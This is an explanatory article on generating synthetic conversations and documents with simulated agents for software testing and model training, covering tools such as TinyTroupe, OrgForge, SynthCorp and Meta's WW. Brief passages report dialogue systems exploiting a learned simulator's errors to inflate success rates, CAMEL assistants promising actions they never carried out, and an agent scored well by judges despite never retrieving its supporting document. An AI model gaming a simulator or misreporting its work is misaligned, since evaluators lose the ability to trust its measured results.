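# Synthetic data from simulated agents: conversations and documents for software testing and model training

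## How simulated agents produce conversations and documents

Synthetic data is data produced by a program rather than recorded from real people or events. Developers can produce it by having language models play the roles of people. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue the text it receives, and current models can hold a conversation, follow instructions and keep to a role. A developer can assign one model the role of a customer and another the role of a support worker, run the exchange and save the transcript. With more roles and a longer run, the same approach produces emails, tickets and reports. The two main uses of the saved material are testing software, where it serves as input and background content, and training other models.

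A *persona* is a written description of a fictional person (age, job, goals, habits) that a model acts out. A *simulated agent* is a program that acts as a person inside a simulation. Today it is usually a language model with a persona, a memory and a set of actions. A *simulated user* is a simulated agent that plays the customer or user of a product or an AI assistant. An *artifact* is a record that a simulated agent produces and the experimenter keeps as data, such as a document, message or ticket. In software testing, a *test oracle* is whatever is used to decide whether a program behaved correctly, such as a piece of code, a second model or a human reader. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen dataset, such as several thousand simulated support calls.

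People turn to simulation mostly because they cannot get enough real records. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, an overview of the field, write that text is abundant on the web but data about how people interact with systems is scarce. Every such record takes a real person's time. Many of the records contain sensitive information, so outside researchers rarely get access to them. Even the logs of a large commercial search engine cover only part of what users need and do. Logs also reflect the version of the system that was running when the company collected them, and a product that nobody has used yet has no logs.

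### Other substitutes for real records

An anonymised record is a real record in which an organisation has removed or masked names, account numbers and similar details. The events in it happened, so a reader who knows enough about them may still recognise the person. A simulated record is not made from a real one.

Statistical generators work on tables. The code example in *TL;DR*, a page by MOSTLY AI, which sells this kind of software, trains a generator on 1,000 rows of a census file and then draws ten new rows. The new rows should show the same patterns as the old ones, such as the relation between age and income. The method needs a real table to start from, and it produces rows without any account of how a person came to have those values.

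The simplest way to get synthetic text is to prompt a model once, for example by asking it for a complaint email. Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024) adds a collection of one billion personas to steer the model towards different texts. But nobody replies to an email generated from a single prompt, and nothing in it depends on an earlier event. In a simulation, a report can follow from a customer's request and a discussion among colleagues, both of which also leave records.

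### From scripted users to simulated towns

Researchers simulated users long before language models could write fluent text. They wanted to train dialogue systems, such as automatic booking services, by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. This takes more conversations than anyone can hold with real people. In 1997 Wieland Eckert, Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini published an early simulated user that picked its next act with a probability that depended only on the system's last act, P(user act | last system act). Such a user has no goal and no memory of earlier turns, so it can easily contradict itself.

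The agenda-based simulator, which Jost Schatzmann and colleagues introduced in 2007, gives the simulated user a goal and an agenda. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) writes the user's state at time t as s_t = (A_t, G_t), where A is the agenda and G the goal. The goal contains constraints (what the user wants) and requests (what the user wants to find out). The agenda is a stack of things to say. It starts with one "inform" act for each constraint and one "request" act for each request, with a "bye" at the bottom. At each turn the simulator takes one or more acts off the top and utters them, and the system's reply can push new acts onto the stack, such as an answer to a question. Strictly speaking, this is a probabilistic framework that can be filled in with hand-written rules, among other ways, though many authors call it a rule-based method.

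Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, filled it in with rules for booking cinema tickets. They drew the users' goals from 280 labelled conversations collected through crowdsourcing. One goal was to book two tickets for *Deadpool* at a named theatre in Seattle, at 9 pm the next day. The booking program had no access to the goal and had to ask the user for the details. At the end, the simulator checked whether the program had booked the right tickets and answered all the user's questions within the permitted number of turns. In one sample conversation, the program booked three tickets for *10 Cloverfield Lane* but never told the user the theatre or the starting time, so the simulator recorded a failure. This check is a simple test oracle, and it works because the goal is stored as data, separately from the conversation.

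Rule-based simulators were laborious to build because people had to write new rules for every domain. Neural networks can instead learn user behaviour from recorded dialogues, but they need a lot of labelled data. Li and colleagues also warned that a dialogue system can learn to exploit a learned simulator's mistakes, which inflates the system's measured success rate.

Simulated users mostly chose from a list of possible actions, such as clicking a link or giving a rating, until large language models allowed them to write any sentence. Balog and Zhai describe this as a move from predictive to generative simulation. They add that it is hard to hold a language model to human limits such as fatigue and poor memory. *MUSE* (2026), a paper on simulating Chinese-speaking users, cites several recent findings that prompting alone does not make a model simulate users faithfully.

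*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of role-playing models to produce conversations in bulk. A person supplies a rough idea, such as developing a trading bot, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. Another model, the "task specifier", turns the idea into a specific task, such as building a bot that reads social media for opinions about a stock and trades on them. The trader, in the user's role, then gives an instruction, and the programmer, in the assistant's role, answers with a solution. They continue until the trader declares the task finished. If M_t is the conversation so far, and U and A are the user and assistant models, the next instruction is I_{t+1} = U(M_t) and the next solution is S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1}). For the main dataset, models also wrote the lists of roles and tasks. Fifty assistant roles, fifty user roles and ten tasks for each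 combination gave 25,000 conversations.

Many of the conversations went wrong. The assistant sometimes began giving orders to the user, repeated the user's instruction back, or said it would do something and then didn't. Some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye. In response, the researchers made the prompts stricter, added a marker for the end of the task, and limited conversations to 40 messages.

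Li, Hammoud and colleagues also compared the results with answers from a single prompt. In 453 human judgements, participants preferred the solution from the role-played conversation 76.3% of the time and the single-prompt answer 10.4% of the time. The comparison probably favours the conversations, because GPT-4 summarised each one into a final solution, while the older GPT-3.5 wrote the single-prompt answers unaided. They also fine-tuned a small model on these conversations and three other generated datasets, an early example of using simulated conversations for model training.

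Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, went from pairs to a town. They placed 25 agents in Smallville, a small game world with houses, a café and a shop. Each agent started with one paragraph about its occupation and relationships. Since two days of events would not fit into the model's input, every agent had a *memory stream*, a dated list of everything it had observed, and a program selected the entries that mattered at a given moment. The selection used the sum of three scores, each scaled to between 0 and 1:

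- Recency, which fell by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the last use of the memory.
- Importance, for which the model itself rated each event from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up).
- Relevance, the similarity in meaning between the memory and the current situation.

When the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, the model drew general conclusions from them ("reflections") and stored these as memories too. The agents also made daily plans. In the best-known run, the researchers gave one agent the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party and another a crush on a neighbour. Over two simulated days, the invitation spread, the second agent invited the neighbour, and five agents came to the café at the right time. Most errors came from failed memory retrieval, invented details and an overly formal way of speaking, all of which also matter when the text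 is kept as data.

### TinyTroupe and its consultancy office

TinyTroupe is an open-source Python library from Microsoft that applies this approach to business settings. In *TinyTroupe* (July 2025), Salem, Sim and colleagues describe it as an extension of the work on Smallville. One of their examples simulates an office of consultants to generate reports. The consultants receive customers, discuss the customers' problems and write the reports.

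An agent begins as a persona file in JSON, a common format for structured text. The file for Oscar, a 30-year-old German architect, gives his education, employer, long-term goals and manner of speaking, and rates his personality on five standard traits (for example, high openness and low neuroticism). Microsoft's *TinyTroupe* project page shows a shorter file for Lisa Carter, a 28-year-old data scientist who is curious, analytical and friendly. Salem and colleagues recommend making files as long and detailed as possible, because the model will otherwise invent missing details in ways the experimenter cannot see or control. Traits that many agents share, such as a political leaning, can go into reusable fragments.

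Writing dozens of such files by hand is tedious. The library therefore has a "factory" that produces a whole population in five steps:

1. The experimenter describes the population in ordinary language, for example as a representative sample of Americans.
2. The factory turns the description into precise dimensions on which the people should differ.
3. It draws up a plan that states how many personas to create for each combination of values.
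4. It flattens the plan into a list with one entry for each person.
5. It generates a full persona from each entry.

These steps use no census data. The language model is instructed to make the population "representative", so the population can only be as accurate as the model's information about the country. Salem and colleagues describe their simulations as approximations of reality and "imaginative exercises".

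An agent receives stimuli, such as a remark from a colleague, and responds with actions. The basic actions are THINK and TALK, and DONE ends the agent's turn. Each agent has an episodic memory, which holds its interactions in order, and a semantic memory, which holds facts without a date. The prompt sent to the model contains general directions, constraints, the persona and the agent's current state of mind. Tools give the agent more actions. For instance, a simulated word processor adds document-writing instructions to the prompt and supplies the code that creates the file.

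An agent on its own does not track time and reacts only when the experimenter addresses it. The shared environment, TinyWorld, advances time in steps of a fixed length, from a minute to a year. It also passes each agent's words to the others and lets the experimenter announce something to all of them at once. A variant limits who can talk to whom, as in a social network.

With only one customer, the consultants would soon run out of things to write about, so TinyTroupe can continue the story. It reads the current state of the agents, the environment and the story so far, then generates a new episode that meets the experimenter's requirements. In the office simulation, the team had to finish with the current customer and receive a request from a new one with a very different type of organisation, size, market and problems. The program announces the episode to all the agents and can repeat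 the process in a loop. This gave Salem and colleagues documents about consumer products, sustainable energy, agricultural supply chains and shipping logistics without their having to invent each case. "Interventions" make smaller corrections when a stated condition holds, for example by putting a new thought into an agent's mind.

Agents sometimes break character because their underlying models were trained to be helpful assistants. TinyTroupe can therefore check an action before it takes effect. A language model scores how well the proposed action fits the persona, from 0 to 9. If the score is too low, the library discards the action and prompts the agent for another, including the reason for the rejection. In a market-research example, an agent named Sophia Patel was about to accept an offer of adults-only holidays. The check gave this a 6 because her persona put family first. The step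 is optional, and in some experiments it improved one quality of the simulation but worsened others.

Agents write the reports with the WRITE_DOCUMENT action, which has a title and a body. In the published example, Lisa Carter writes a report for a customer called MultiLever, which faces inflation and falling consumer demand. The report opens with an executive summary, then covers the company's product lines (food, home appliances and toys). The recommendations for these include biodegradable packaging for the food products.

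The first documents could have any number of sections, but each section had only one or two paragraphs. Salem and colleagues added a separate enrichment step instead of rewriting the word processor's prompts. This step expands a finished text to meet a list of requirements, and it also works on other kinds of content. The experimenter can supply background from the simulation to guide the expansion. Without it, the added paragraphs have little connection to what happened in the office. The published measurements cover brainstorming sessions and debates, so the evidence for the quality of the office documents consists of examples. All the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from 2024, and a stronger model might produce fuller documents from the start.

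At the end, an exporter saves each document as an ordinary file, such as a Word document or a PDF. For conversations, a "reducer" uses fixed rules to turn the simulation's events into chat data. If the experimenter wants a summary instead, such as a list of the ideas from a meeting, a language model extracts it. Salem and colleagues name software testing and model training as the uses for the exported documents, and the project page also lists both. On that page, Microsoft warns that the library is experimental, that its output may contain factual errors, and that users must review it.

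### SDialog and the call-centre test

*SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025) is a second open-source toolkit for both purposes, with a focus on conversations. It provides more than 30 ready-made persona types, including customers, teachers and nurses. Components called "orchestrators" monitor a dialogue and insert instructions when a condition is met. For example, one can keep a conversation between 8 and 12 turns long, and another can tell an agent to be brief and give an example when the other speaker says it is confused. Each saved dialogue includes the turns, any calls to external tools, the personas, the model name and the random seed, which helps other researchers trace or repeat it.

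Burdisso and colleagues' main example tests a support agent for a call centre. The agent has three tools: one verifies the caller's account, one changes the address and one looks up service plans. It must verify the account before changing an address, but not before answering a question about service plans. The researchers created ten simulated customers for each of these two situations, ranging from rude to very polite, and had GPT-4.1 play them. They tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3 as the support agent, running ten conversations between each model and each of the 20 customers, or 200 per model.

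Two test oracles judged the results. A language model read each conversation and decided whether the agent had asked for verification, and a piece of code checked whether the agent had called the tools in the right order. When customers wanted to change an address, the results were as follows:

| Support agent | Asked for verification | Called the tools correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 82% | 1% |
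| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 33% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 97% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 100% | 56% |

Each percentage comes from 100 conversations with only ten different customers, so the exact values could change with another group. The difference between the columns is much too large to be explained by the choice of customers. The smallest model asked for verification in most conversations but almost never carried out the procedure. An oracle that checked only whether the model asked would have missed this fault.

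## Keeping generated documents consistent with one another

In the call-centre test, the transcript and the record of tool calls were often inconsistent. A simulated company has this problem on a larger scale, because one event can affect dozens of documents. If a database fails for three days, the chat messages, the support ticket, the engineers' report and the customer's invoice should all be consistent with that failure.

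Documents can be *internally consistent*, meaning that they agree with each other, without being *factually accurate*, meaning that they agree with what happened in the simulation. Suppose the simulated fault was in the database, but the model writes in the first chat message that the network failed. If the later documents repeat this, a reader who compares them will find no contradiction. To find the error, the reader needs an *event log*, which is the simulation's record of what happened, separate from the text.

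### How OrgForge separates facts from prose

Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge*, describes an open-source simulator of a software company that keeps such a log. Ordinary code controls the facts, while language models propose events and write the documents. The system has four parts, M = (S, P, V, E):

- S is the state: the current values of everything that can change, such as the health of the computer systems (0 to 100), team morale (0 to 1), open tickets and each engineer's stress.
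- P stands for the planners, language models that propose what each department will do.
- V is the validator, a piece of code that returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) for each proposed event.
- E is the event log. The program can add entries to it but cannot change old ones.

A simulated day runs as follows:

1. Code works out how much work each engineer can take on and assigns the tickets. Engineers who are on call or under heavy stress get less.
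2. The engineering planner proposes events in a structured format. The planners for sales, design and other departments receive this plan and respond to it.
3. The validator checks each proposal. Everyone involved must exist, for example, and the company cannot hold a celebration while system health is below 40.
4. Code carries out the accepted events, updates the state and writes the log entries.
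5. A language model receives the relevant facts and writes the message, ticket or report. The prompt for an incident summary, for instance, already contains the cause of the incident.
6. At the end of the day, code updates morale, stress and working relationships.

Each employee also has a separate clock. When several employees take part in an exchange, the program sets their clocks to the latest time among them before the next step, so that nobody answers a message before receiving it.

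The separation is less strict than this outline suggests. Models still make some decisions, such as whether a code review ends in approval. They enter the verdict in a separate field, and the program ignores the wording of the review. This protects the log, but a friendly review can still accompany a rejection. Flynt states that no change of state depends on prose, yet the simulator adjusts employees' stress by up to five points based on the mood of chat messages.

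Flynt ran the simulator for 60 days with 41 employees, eight customers and seven suppliers. Four employees left and four joined. The run produced 4,788 artifacts, including 3,158 chat threads, 552 emails, 474 internal web pages, 328 work tickets and 193 meeting transcripts, but only eight invoices. About a third of the log's 16,792 entries are automatic readings of system health, taken every 15 minutes.

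### Tracing a $200 credit

One worked example starts from a question: why does the invoice for a customer named Acme Corp include a $200 credit? The log contains this chain of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 8, 09:15 | A fault in Redis, a data store, causes an outage. System health falls from 85 to 42. |
| Day 8, 09:18 | Acme depends on Redis, so the program raises its support ticket to urgent. |
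| Day 8, 09:20 | System health is below 60, so the program marks Acme's contract renewal as at risk. |
| Day 8, 11:42 | Acme complains by email. |
| Day 10, 23:32 | The outage ends after 62.3 hours. |
| After the simulation | The program produces the invoice. |

Acme pays $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month. Under its contract, it receives a credit of 2% of the monthly fee for each "breach day". The outage fell on three calendar days and the contract allows one, which leaves two breach days. The credit is therefore $5,000 × 0.02 × 2 = $200.

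A search system has no access to the log and must work out the answer from documents. The five relevant ones are the automatic alert in the chat program, the support ticket, Acme's complaint email, the engineers' outage report (the "postmortem") and the invoice. Flynt requires the system to find at least three. The invoice contains the amount, the rate and the number of breach days, but not the cause. The postmortem names the Redis fault but does not mention the credit. The email confirms that the outage affected Acme.

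The postmortem in the example is dated Day 9, but the outage it reports on lasted until late on Day 10. The separate clocks therefore do not guarantee a sensible order of events. Flynt left timing errors out of the comparison with other methods, treating them as a matter of the simulator's design.

### The comparison over ten incidents

That comparison covered ten incidents and two simpler methods. In both methods, a model wrote five documents about each incident from a short brief. It wrote each document separately in the "parallel" method, while in the "chained" method each prompt also included all the earlier documents.

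Entity agreement covers mentions of people, software components and ticket numbers. The accuracy score is a weighted sum, 0.35 s_ent + 0.45 s_nli + 0.20 s_num. The first term, s_ent, is the share of recorded names and identifiers that appear in the text. The next, s_nli, is a second language model's estimate of whether the text supports the recorded facts. The last, s_num, checks numbers and accepts a difference of up to 15%, so a document that gave the 62.3-hour outage as 70 hours would pass this check.

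| Method | Entity agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Chained | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| OrgForge | 0.99 (different measure) | 0.996 |

Feeding earlier documents into later prompts made the documents agree more often on names, but it hardly changed their accuracy. Flynt attributes this to "consistent hallucination", in which a model invents a fact in one document and repeats it in later ones. The explanation is plausible, and the parallel and chained scores are comparable with each other, but they do not include a count of repeated inventions. The margins of error are also wide because there were ten incidents, with 95% confidence intervals for accuracy of 0.46 to 0.60 (parallel) and 0.48 to 0.60 (chained).

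OrgForge's lead is harder to interpret. Flynt scored OrgForge's documents against the log entry for the start of the incident, but scored the others against the brief. The published breakdown of the accuracy score covers only OrgForge, so readers cannot tell whether the simpler methods scored badly because the model invented facts, left facts out, or expressed them in words that the scoring missed. A further test could put the same logged facts into every prompt without running a simulation, which would separate the benefit of the simulator from the benefit of telling the model what to write.

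The agreement scores are not comparable either. OrgForge's score is the share of mentioned entities that appear in the log's records. The other methods are scored by the Jaccard index, which is the number of entities two documents share divided by the number that appear in either. If one document mentions Redis and an engineer, and another mentions only Redis, their Jaccard index is 1/2 even if every mention is correct. Flynt also built the simulator, chose the rival methods and ran the test. The results are good evidence that models usually reproduce facts from their prompts, but weak evidence for the size of OrgForge's advantage.

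### The event log as an answer key

Because the log is structured data, a researcher can also use it to grade answers to questions about the documents. Flynt limits these questions to events that the same settings and random seed always reproduce, such as outages, departures and the list of affected customers. The answers stay the same even though daily activities and the wording of the documents can vary between runs.

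The log also accounts for the emails customers don't send. Code has customers write only under set conditions, such as when a component they depend on fails or their contract is within 60 days of renewal. A customer that uses Kafka and PostgreSQL has no reason to complain about a Redis outage, so the lack of a complaint is consistent with the simulated world rather than a gap in the data.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), a follow-up, uses logs to check how an AI agent arrived at an answer. One question is whether an employee named Morgan could have known on 5 March that a customer might leave. If the risk was first reported on 12 March, an agent that relies on that report has used information Morgan did not have. Another question is whether anyone wrote a postmortem for an incident. A correct "no" earns only part of the score, and the rest depends on whether the agent searched the places where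 a postmortem should be.

In one case, two language models acting as judges scored an agent's answer at least 0.85 out of 1. A check against the agent's recorded searches scored it 0, because the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. Such checks require machine-readable rules about who can see which documents and where an agent must look. In Flynt's system, software drafts these rules from an observed run and a person reviews them.

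### SynthCorp and models that design the events

OrgForge's incidents are all failures of computer systems, and other kinds of incident would need new code. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, has language models design the events too. A user describes a business and the complications its data should contain. A model proposes types of event in ordinary language, which the user can edit or reject. The model then translates each type into a program built from twelve basic operations, such as creating a table, inserting rows or writing a document. Other software checks the programs, places the events on a calendar, runs them and logs every operation.

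In the main example, a coffee shop starts recording its customers' milk choices on day 3 of 14. This one event adds a column to the sales table, leaves the column empty for earlier sales, saves a copy of the old table and produces a memo about the new menu. The table and the memo agree because they come from the same event.

Zhang and colleagues generated data for seven businesses, the largest with about 1,400 tables and 1,400 documents. Automatic checks found almost no structural errors, such as a sale linked to a nonexistent customer. A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked for errors of meaning and found that 3.6% of operations in the six smaller datasets and 7.1% in the largest did not do what they were supposed to, mostly because a document gave figures, status codes or column descriptions that contradicted the data. Zhang and colleagues say the reference answers avoid these errors because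 a program computes the answers from the finished database. However, someone who relied on a faulty document could still reach a different answer.

The log also revealed a mistake in the answer key. Part of one task was to find how many members of a loyalty scheme had Bronze status on 21 August 2026. The first reference answer was 880, the number in the current membership table. A panel of language models compared this answer with the log and found that an event on 26 August had overwritten some members' status. A table of past values gave the correct number, 826. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 880 in all 12 attempts, and a person who saw only the finished database could easily have accepted that number too.

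### A language model as the record keeper

Simulated conversations need stable facts too. In the PayPal paper *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026) generate customer-service conversations in which an assistant calls tools, such as a payment lookup. A language model simulates the tools and could invent a payment in one turn, and the rest of the conversation would then build on it.

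To prevent this, another model, the "state manager", keeps a structured description of the customer's accounts and payments. If S_{t−1} is the state before a tool call a_t, the simulated tool returns r_t = LLM_tool(T, S_{t−1}, a_t), where T describes what the tool can do. The manager then updates the state to S_t = LLM_state(S_{t−1}, a_t, r_t). The state may include only facts from the original scenario and facts created by tools with permission to change records. The scenarios are also checked before use. For example, if a customer disputes a charge, the account must contain at least one transaction.

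OrgForge's validator is code, whereas here the rule is an instruction to a language model. Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that the state manager may make subtle mistakes when an operation changes several records or is only partly reversed. Their main evidence is that a judge model gave 49,331 conversations an average score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool calls and results, but they have not compared its ratings with human ones. The criterion is whether the assistant invented something, so it does not directly measure whether the simulated tools respected the state. There was also no comparison run without the state manager, so the score does not show how much the manager contributed.

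### Mailboxes and apps with prepared content

Developers can avoid part of the problem by preparing all the content in advance. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tests email assistants on a fixed mailbox of 65 invented messages, with themes taken from the emails of the energy company Enron. The senders also appear in the contact list and as meeting guests, and the to-do list refers to projects from the messages. Two meetings overlap on purpose so that an assistant can run into a conflict.

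The mailbox becomes inconsistent when the assistant changes something, because the system records each change in a separate list but continues to show messages from the original data. An email that the assistant has moved may still appear in the inbox. In one recorded run, an assistant that had to sort messages into three folders moved some, listed the messages again, created the same three folders a second time and ran out of steps. Singh and colleagues note that this run does not show how much of the failure came from poor planning and how much from the mailbox not updating.

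*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses live databases, so an email that an agent deletes moves to the trash. Its ten imitation apps share 100 personas and 201 entities, such as companies and bands. Models wrote the content from these profiles in advance, which gives the apps "a degree of in-world consistency". Even so, the app for academic papers lists the main user, Chris Taylor, a 29-year-old product associate, as a PhD candidate with 1,569 citations.

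While checking the tasks, Maldaner and colleagues also removed some ambiguity. One task told the agent to report any message about failures in a website's payment system. Some background messages mentioned faults on the checkout page, which might have had the same cause. The researchers replaced those messages because they did not want to test how agents resolve such ambiguity.

### The errors and contradictions of real archives

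Doubts of this kind are common in real offices. During an outage, engineers may suspect the wrong component for hours, and colleagues may later remember the same meeting differently. In OrgForge, the prompt for an incident summary contains the true cause, so the simulated author has little chance to be wrong about it. OrgForge's accuracy of 0.996 therefore also shows how far its documents are from a real archive, whose authors had to find the cause themselves. A search system that works well on such documents may still fail when two sources conflict.

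OrgForge includes other imperfections. Employees chat about things unrelated to work, and one expert left 639 days before the simulation began, so nobody is responsible for that person's systems. About 70% of the decisions from video meetings appear only in the transcripts. These imperfections make information harder to find but do not make the documents wrong. *WinSyn* (2026), on generated company emails, likewise requires data "free of plot holes" but values rejected options, abandoned threads and unanswered emails because they show what the company did not pursue.

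Code can also add errors deliberately. In *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026) describe their company's generator, which derives the data of 66 business products from one shared set of facts. It plants flaws such as duplicates, empty fields and inconsistent spellings in 3% of records. A duplicate customer caused by a typing error appears in the sales database but not in the call-recording system, as it would in a real company. In SynthCorp, contradictions arise when rules change and old documents remain. For 64% of its tasks, the documents or the glossary contain an outdated version of a necessary fact.

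Planted errors cover only what the designers thought of, and generated data has unintended flaws that real records lack. Zhang and colleagues compared their simulated bank with real records from a Czech bank. The real balances always matched the transactions, but the simulated ones matched only 92.3% of the time, because the payroll event used out-of-date balances. Fragments of database code appear in 93% of SynthCorp's documents. Such fragments would be unusual in ordinary company memos, and they make the documents' rules easier to apply.

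A simulator could imitate honest human mistakes more closely by logging agents' beliefs as well as events. For example, the log might record that the database failed at 09:15 and that an engineer blamed the network until noon. The engineer's messages during those hours could then be wrong without introducing errors into the answer key.

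## Testing software with simulated users

A software test needs an input, a starting state and an oracle. Suppose a developer wants to test the "delete" button of a messaging app. The input is a tap on the button. The state is an account that already contains messages, since a new account has nothing to delete. The oracle is a way to tell whether the app behaved correctly, such as checking that the message has disappeared for both people in the conversation.

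Simulated users can supply the input and state for a software test. They tap buttons, type text and talk to chatbots, and after enough use their accounts contain posts, friends and messages. Tests also need an oracle, a way to tell whether the software behaved correctly, because a simulated user can tap "delete" and carry on without noticing that the message is still there. A simulated company's event log can serve as an answer key, but most apps have no record of what should have happened, so testers need other ways to recognise faults.

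### Bots on Facebook's own code

*WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, which simulates Facebook's users with bots, and calls the general approach *web-enabled simulation*. WW runs on Facebook's real software, whereas a conventional simulation of a social network starts with a simplified model of the network. A faithful model of Facebook would be hard to build because the platform has hundreds of millions of lines of code. When one bot sends another a friend request, the request passes through the same back-end code (the part that runs on the company's servers) as a request from a person. The bots call this code directly instead of using the app's screens, so this version of WW could not find faults in the screens.

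Because bots and real users share the same infrastructure, Facebook has to keep them apart. Privacy rules prevent the bots from affecting real accounts, and a layer of software called the "mechanism" limits what each bot can see and do. Facebook must also keep the bots' activity out of its statistics and stop the bots from crashing the service or using up its computing power. Bots that only observe could, in principle, run on real data because they change nothing, but some actions that look like observations do change something. For example, opening a message marks it as read, so WW treats fetching the message as an action and reading its text as an observation.

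The simplest WW bots picked actions at random from a list, while others followed rules or learned by trial and error. None of them were language models. In one example, a scammer bot earns a reward for finding suitable victims, and rule-based bots play the potential victims. Engineers can then vary the mechanism's settings to find which ones hinder the scammer, without changing the platform's code.

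Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish *platform realism*, how much a simulation uses the real platform, from *end-user realism*, how closely the bots behave like real people. WW has platform realism by design. End-user realism is optional, because a bot that behaves oddly can still expose a real fault in the code, and engineers may want to imitate unusual behaviour or try out a feature that nobody has used yet.

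The approach targets "social bugs", which arise when users interact with each other. Conventional tests usually follow a single user and avoid contact between test accounts because it makes results less repeatable. When Ahlgren and colleagues analysed the production bugs with the greatest impact, up to 25% were social bugs. At least 10% of those had an automated oracle (a program that detects the bug) suited to this kind of simulation. Bots might trigger the others without any program detecting them.

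### Populated and empty accounts

*Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) reports a direct test of how much the state of an account matters. Meta used WW to fill test accounts with content. Each test user has a persona that specifies only how often the user posts, comments or sends messages. A population for testing Marketplace, Facebook's section for buying and selling, might contain 10% frequent sellers and 90% ordinary users. Meta had 18 such populations for automated testing, with more than 86,000 test users.

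The tests came from Sapienz, Meta's automatic testing tool. Sapienz logs into an account, lists the possible actions on the current screen, carries one out and repeats this until it reaches a set limit. The researchers ran it with populated accounts and with empty ones, keeping the rest of the set-up identical. They tested five apps on ten successive internal versions ("builds") from July and August 2023, with 2,000 runs per build. A test failed if the app crashed, and a separate program grouped crashes with the same cause.

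| App | Crashes found with empty accounts | With populated accounts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook for Android | 120 | 386 | 222% |
| Facebook for iOS | 24 | 31 | 29% |
| Messenger for Android | 50 | 63 | 26% |
| Messenger for iOS | 43 | 52 | 21% |
| Instagram for Android | 23 | 28 | 22% |
| Total | 260 | 560 | 115% |

Facebook for Android accounted for 266 of the 300 additional crashes behind the published 115% increase. Crashes in the other four apps combined rose from 140 to 174, an increase of 24%. Facebook's large number of features cannot fully explain the Android result, because crashes in the iOS version rose only 29%. A company with a different app would probably see an increase closer to these smaller ones, and perhaps less if its users accumulate little content.

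The researchers also measured coverage, or how much of the app the tests reached. They counted "endpoints", which are entry points such as app screens, and probes that developers had placed in the code to record important events. They report average increases of 61% for endpoints and 38% for probes, but the increases in their totals are smaller. Endpoints rose from 1,127 to 1,718 (52%), and probes from 3,426 to 4,578 (34%). The larger percentages appear to come from counting everything that only the populated accounts reached (692 endpoints, or 61% of 1,127) without subtracting what only the empty accounts reached (101 endpoints).

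Those 101 endpoints had two main explanations. Some belong to the welcome process for new users, which an established account never goes through. Others are deeply nested pages, such as individual settings. An empty account has no posts or messages to tap, so Sapienz has fewer choices on each screen and is more likely to end up in the settings. In tests of a single build, the empty accounts also found 18 crashes that the populated accounts missed, while the populated accounts found 94 that the empty ones missed. Over ten builds, the populated accounts found all the crashes that the empty ones did. A team that tests continuously can therefore rely mostly on populated accounts, but a quick check of one build benefits from both.

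The experiment did not include accounts filled with random text and arbitrary friendships, so it shows the value of having state but not of making that state realistic. For an automatic tool such as Sapienz, a meaningless post may be as useful as a plausible one if it leads to the same screens.

Meta also maintains the Test Universe, a separate world of about 82,000 test users whose accounts gain new content every day. Employees can take over one of these accounts to try out features by hand, and the program automatically makes it friends with their teammates' test users. More than 21,000 employees had claimed an account by August 2023. Early users grew tired of the randomly generated text, images and videos, which resembled typical posts, because they wanted content that meant something to them. Alshahwan and colleagues therefore let employees choose topics of interest for their test user,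 and found that this reduced fatigue without requiring anyone to write individual posts.

Accumulated state also causes practical problems. Automated tests gradually use it up. Once they have opened all the messages, no unread notifications remain to test, so Meta retires each account after a set number of uses. Crashes can be hard to reproduce because they may depend on the accounts of the test user's friends. Copying one account and repeating its actions may not be enough, so engineers might have to restore part of the social network as it was before the crash.

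### Personas as software testers

Alshahwan and colleagues suggested that language models could in future supply content and interactions. Language models can also replace the automatic tool that explores the app. *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* (Yu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents PersonaTester, which does this to imitate crowdsourced testing. In crowdsourced testing, a company pays many people to try out an app, partly because they use it in different ways.

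To build the personas, the researchers took 1,500 records of human testing sessions and labelled each one in three respects:

- Mindset: the tester works through the app in order, or jumps around.
- Strategy: the tester concentrates on clickable elements, on the app's main functions, or on fields for typing.
- Input habit: the tester types short valid text, long valid text, or invalid text.

This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible combinations. Nine of them each accounted for more than 1% of the sessions, and together they covered 95.4%. These nine became the personas. They describe only habits that affect how someone tests software, and include no age, job or biography.

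At each step, PersonaTester converts a screenshot into a structured list of buttons and fields. The language model first generates a testing goal, such as changing an alarm, and then chooses a specific action that suits its persona. Another model checks whether the action had the intended effect and whether the screen looks faulty. The experiment used 15 mobile apps with one task each. Every agent attempted every task five times, for 20 minutes each time. The comparison agent, called Persona X, used the same system without a persona.

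With the same number of runs each, Persona X triggered 22 different crashes, while the individual personas triggered between 29 and 38. To compare Persona X fairly with all nine personas as a group, Yu and colleagues also ran it nine times and pooled the results. They report that the nine personas still found substantially more crashes, with more than 100 in total.

The evidence is weaker for functional bugs, in which the app keeps running but does the wrong thing. Three of the researchers confirmed each one by hand. The nine personas together found 11, including all three that Persona X found. However, the results for Persona X appear as a single agent's, and the researchers do not state that they gave it nine times as many runs for this comparison. Individually, the personas found between two and six functional bugs, with an average of 3.4, which is hardly more than Persona X's three. The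 personas found different bugs from one another, but nine attempts without a persona might also have found additional bugs.

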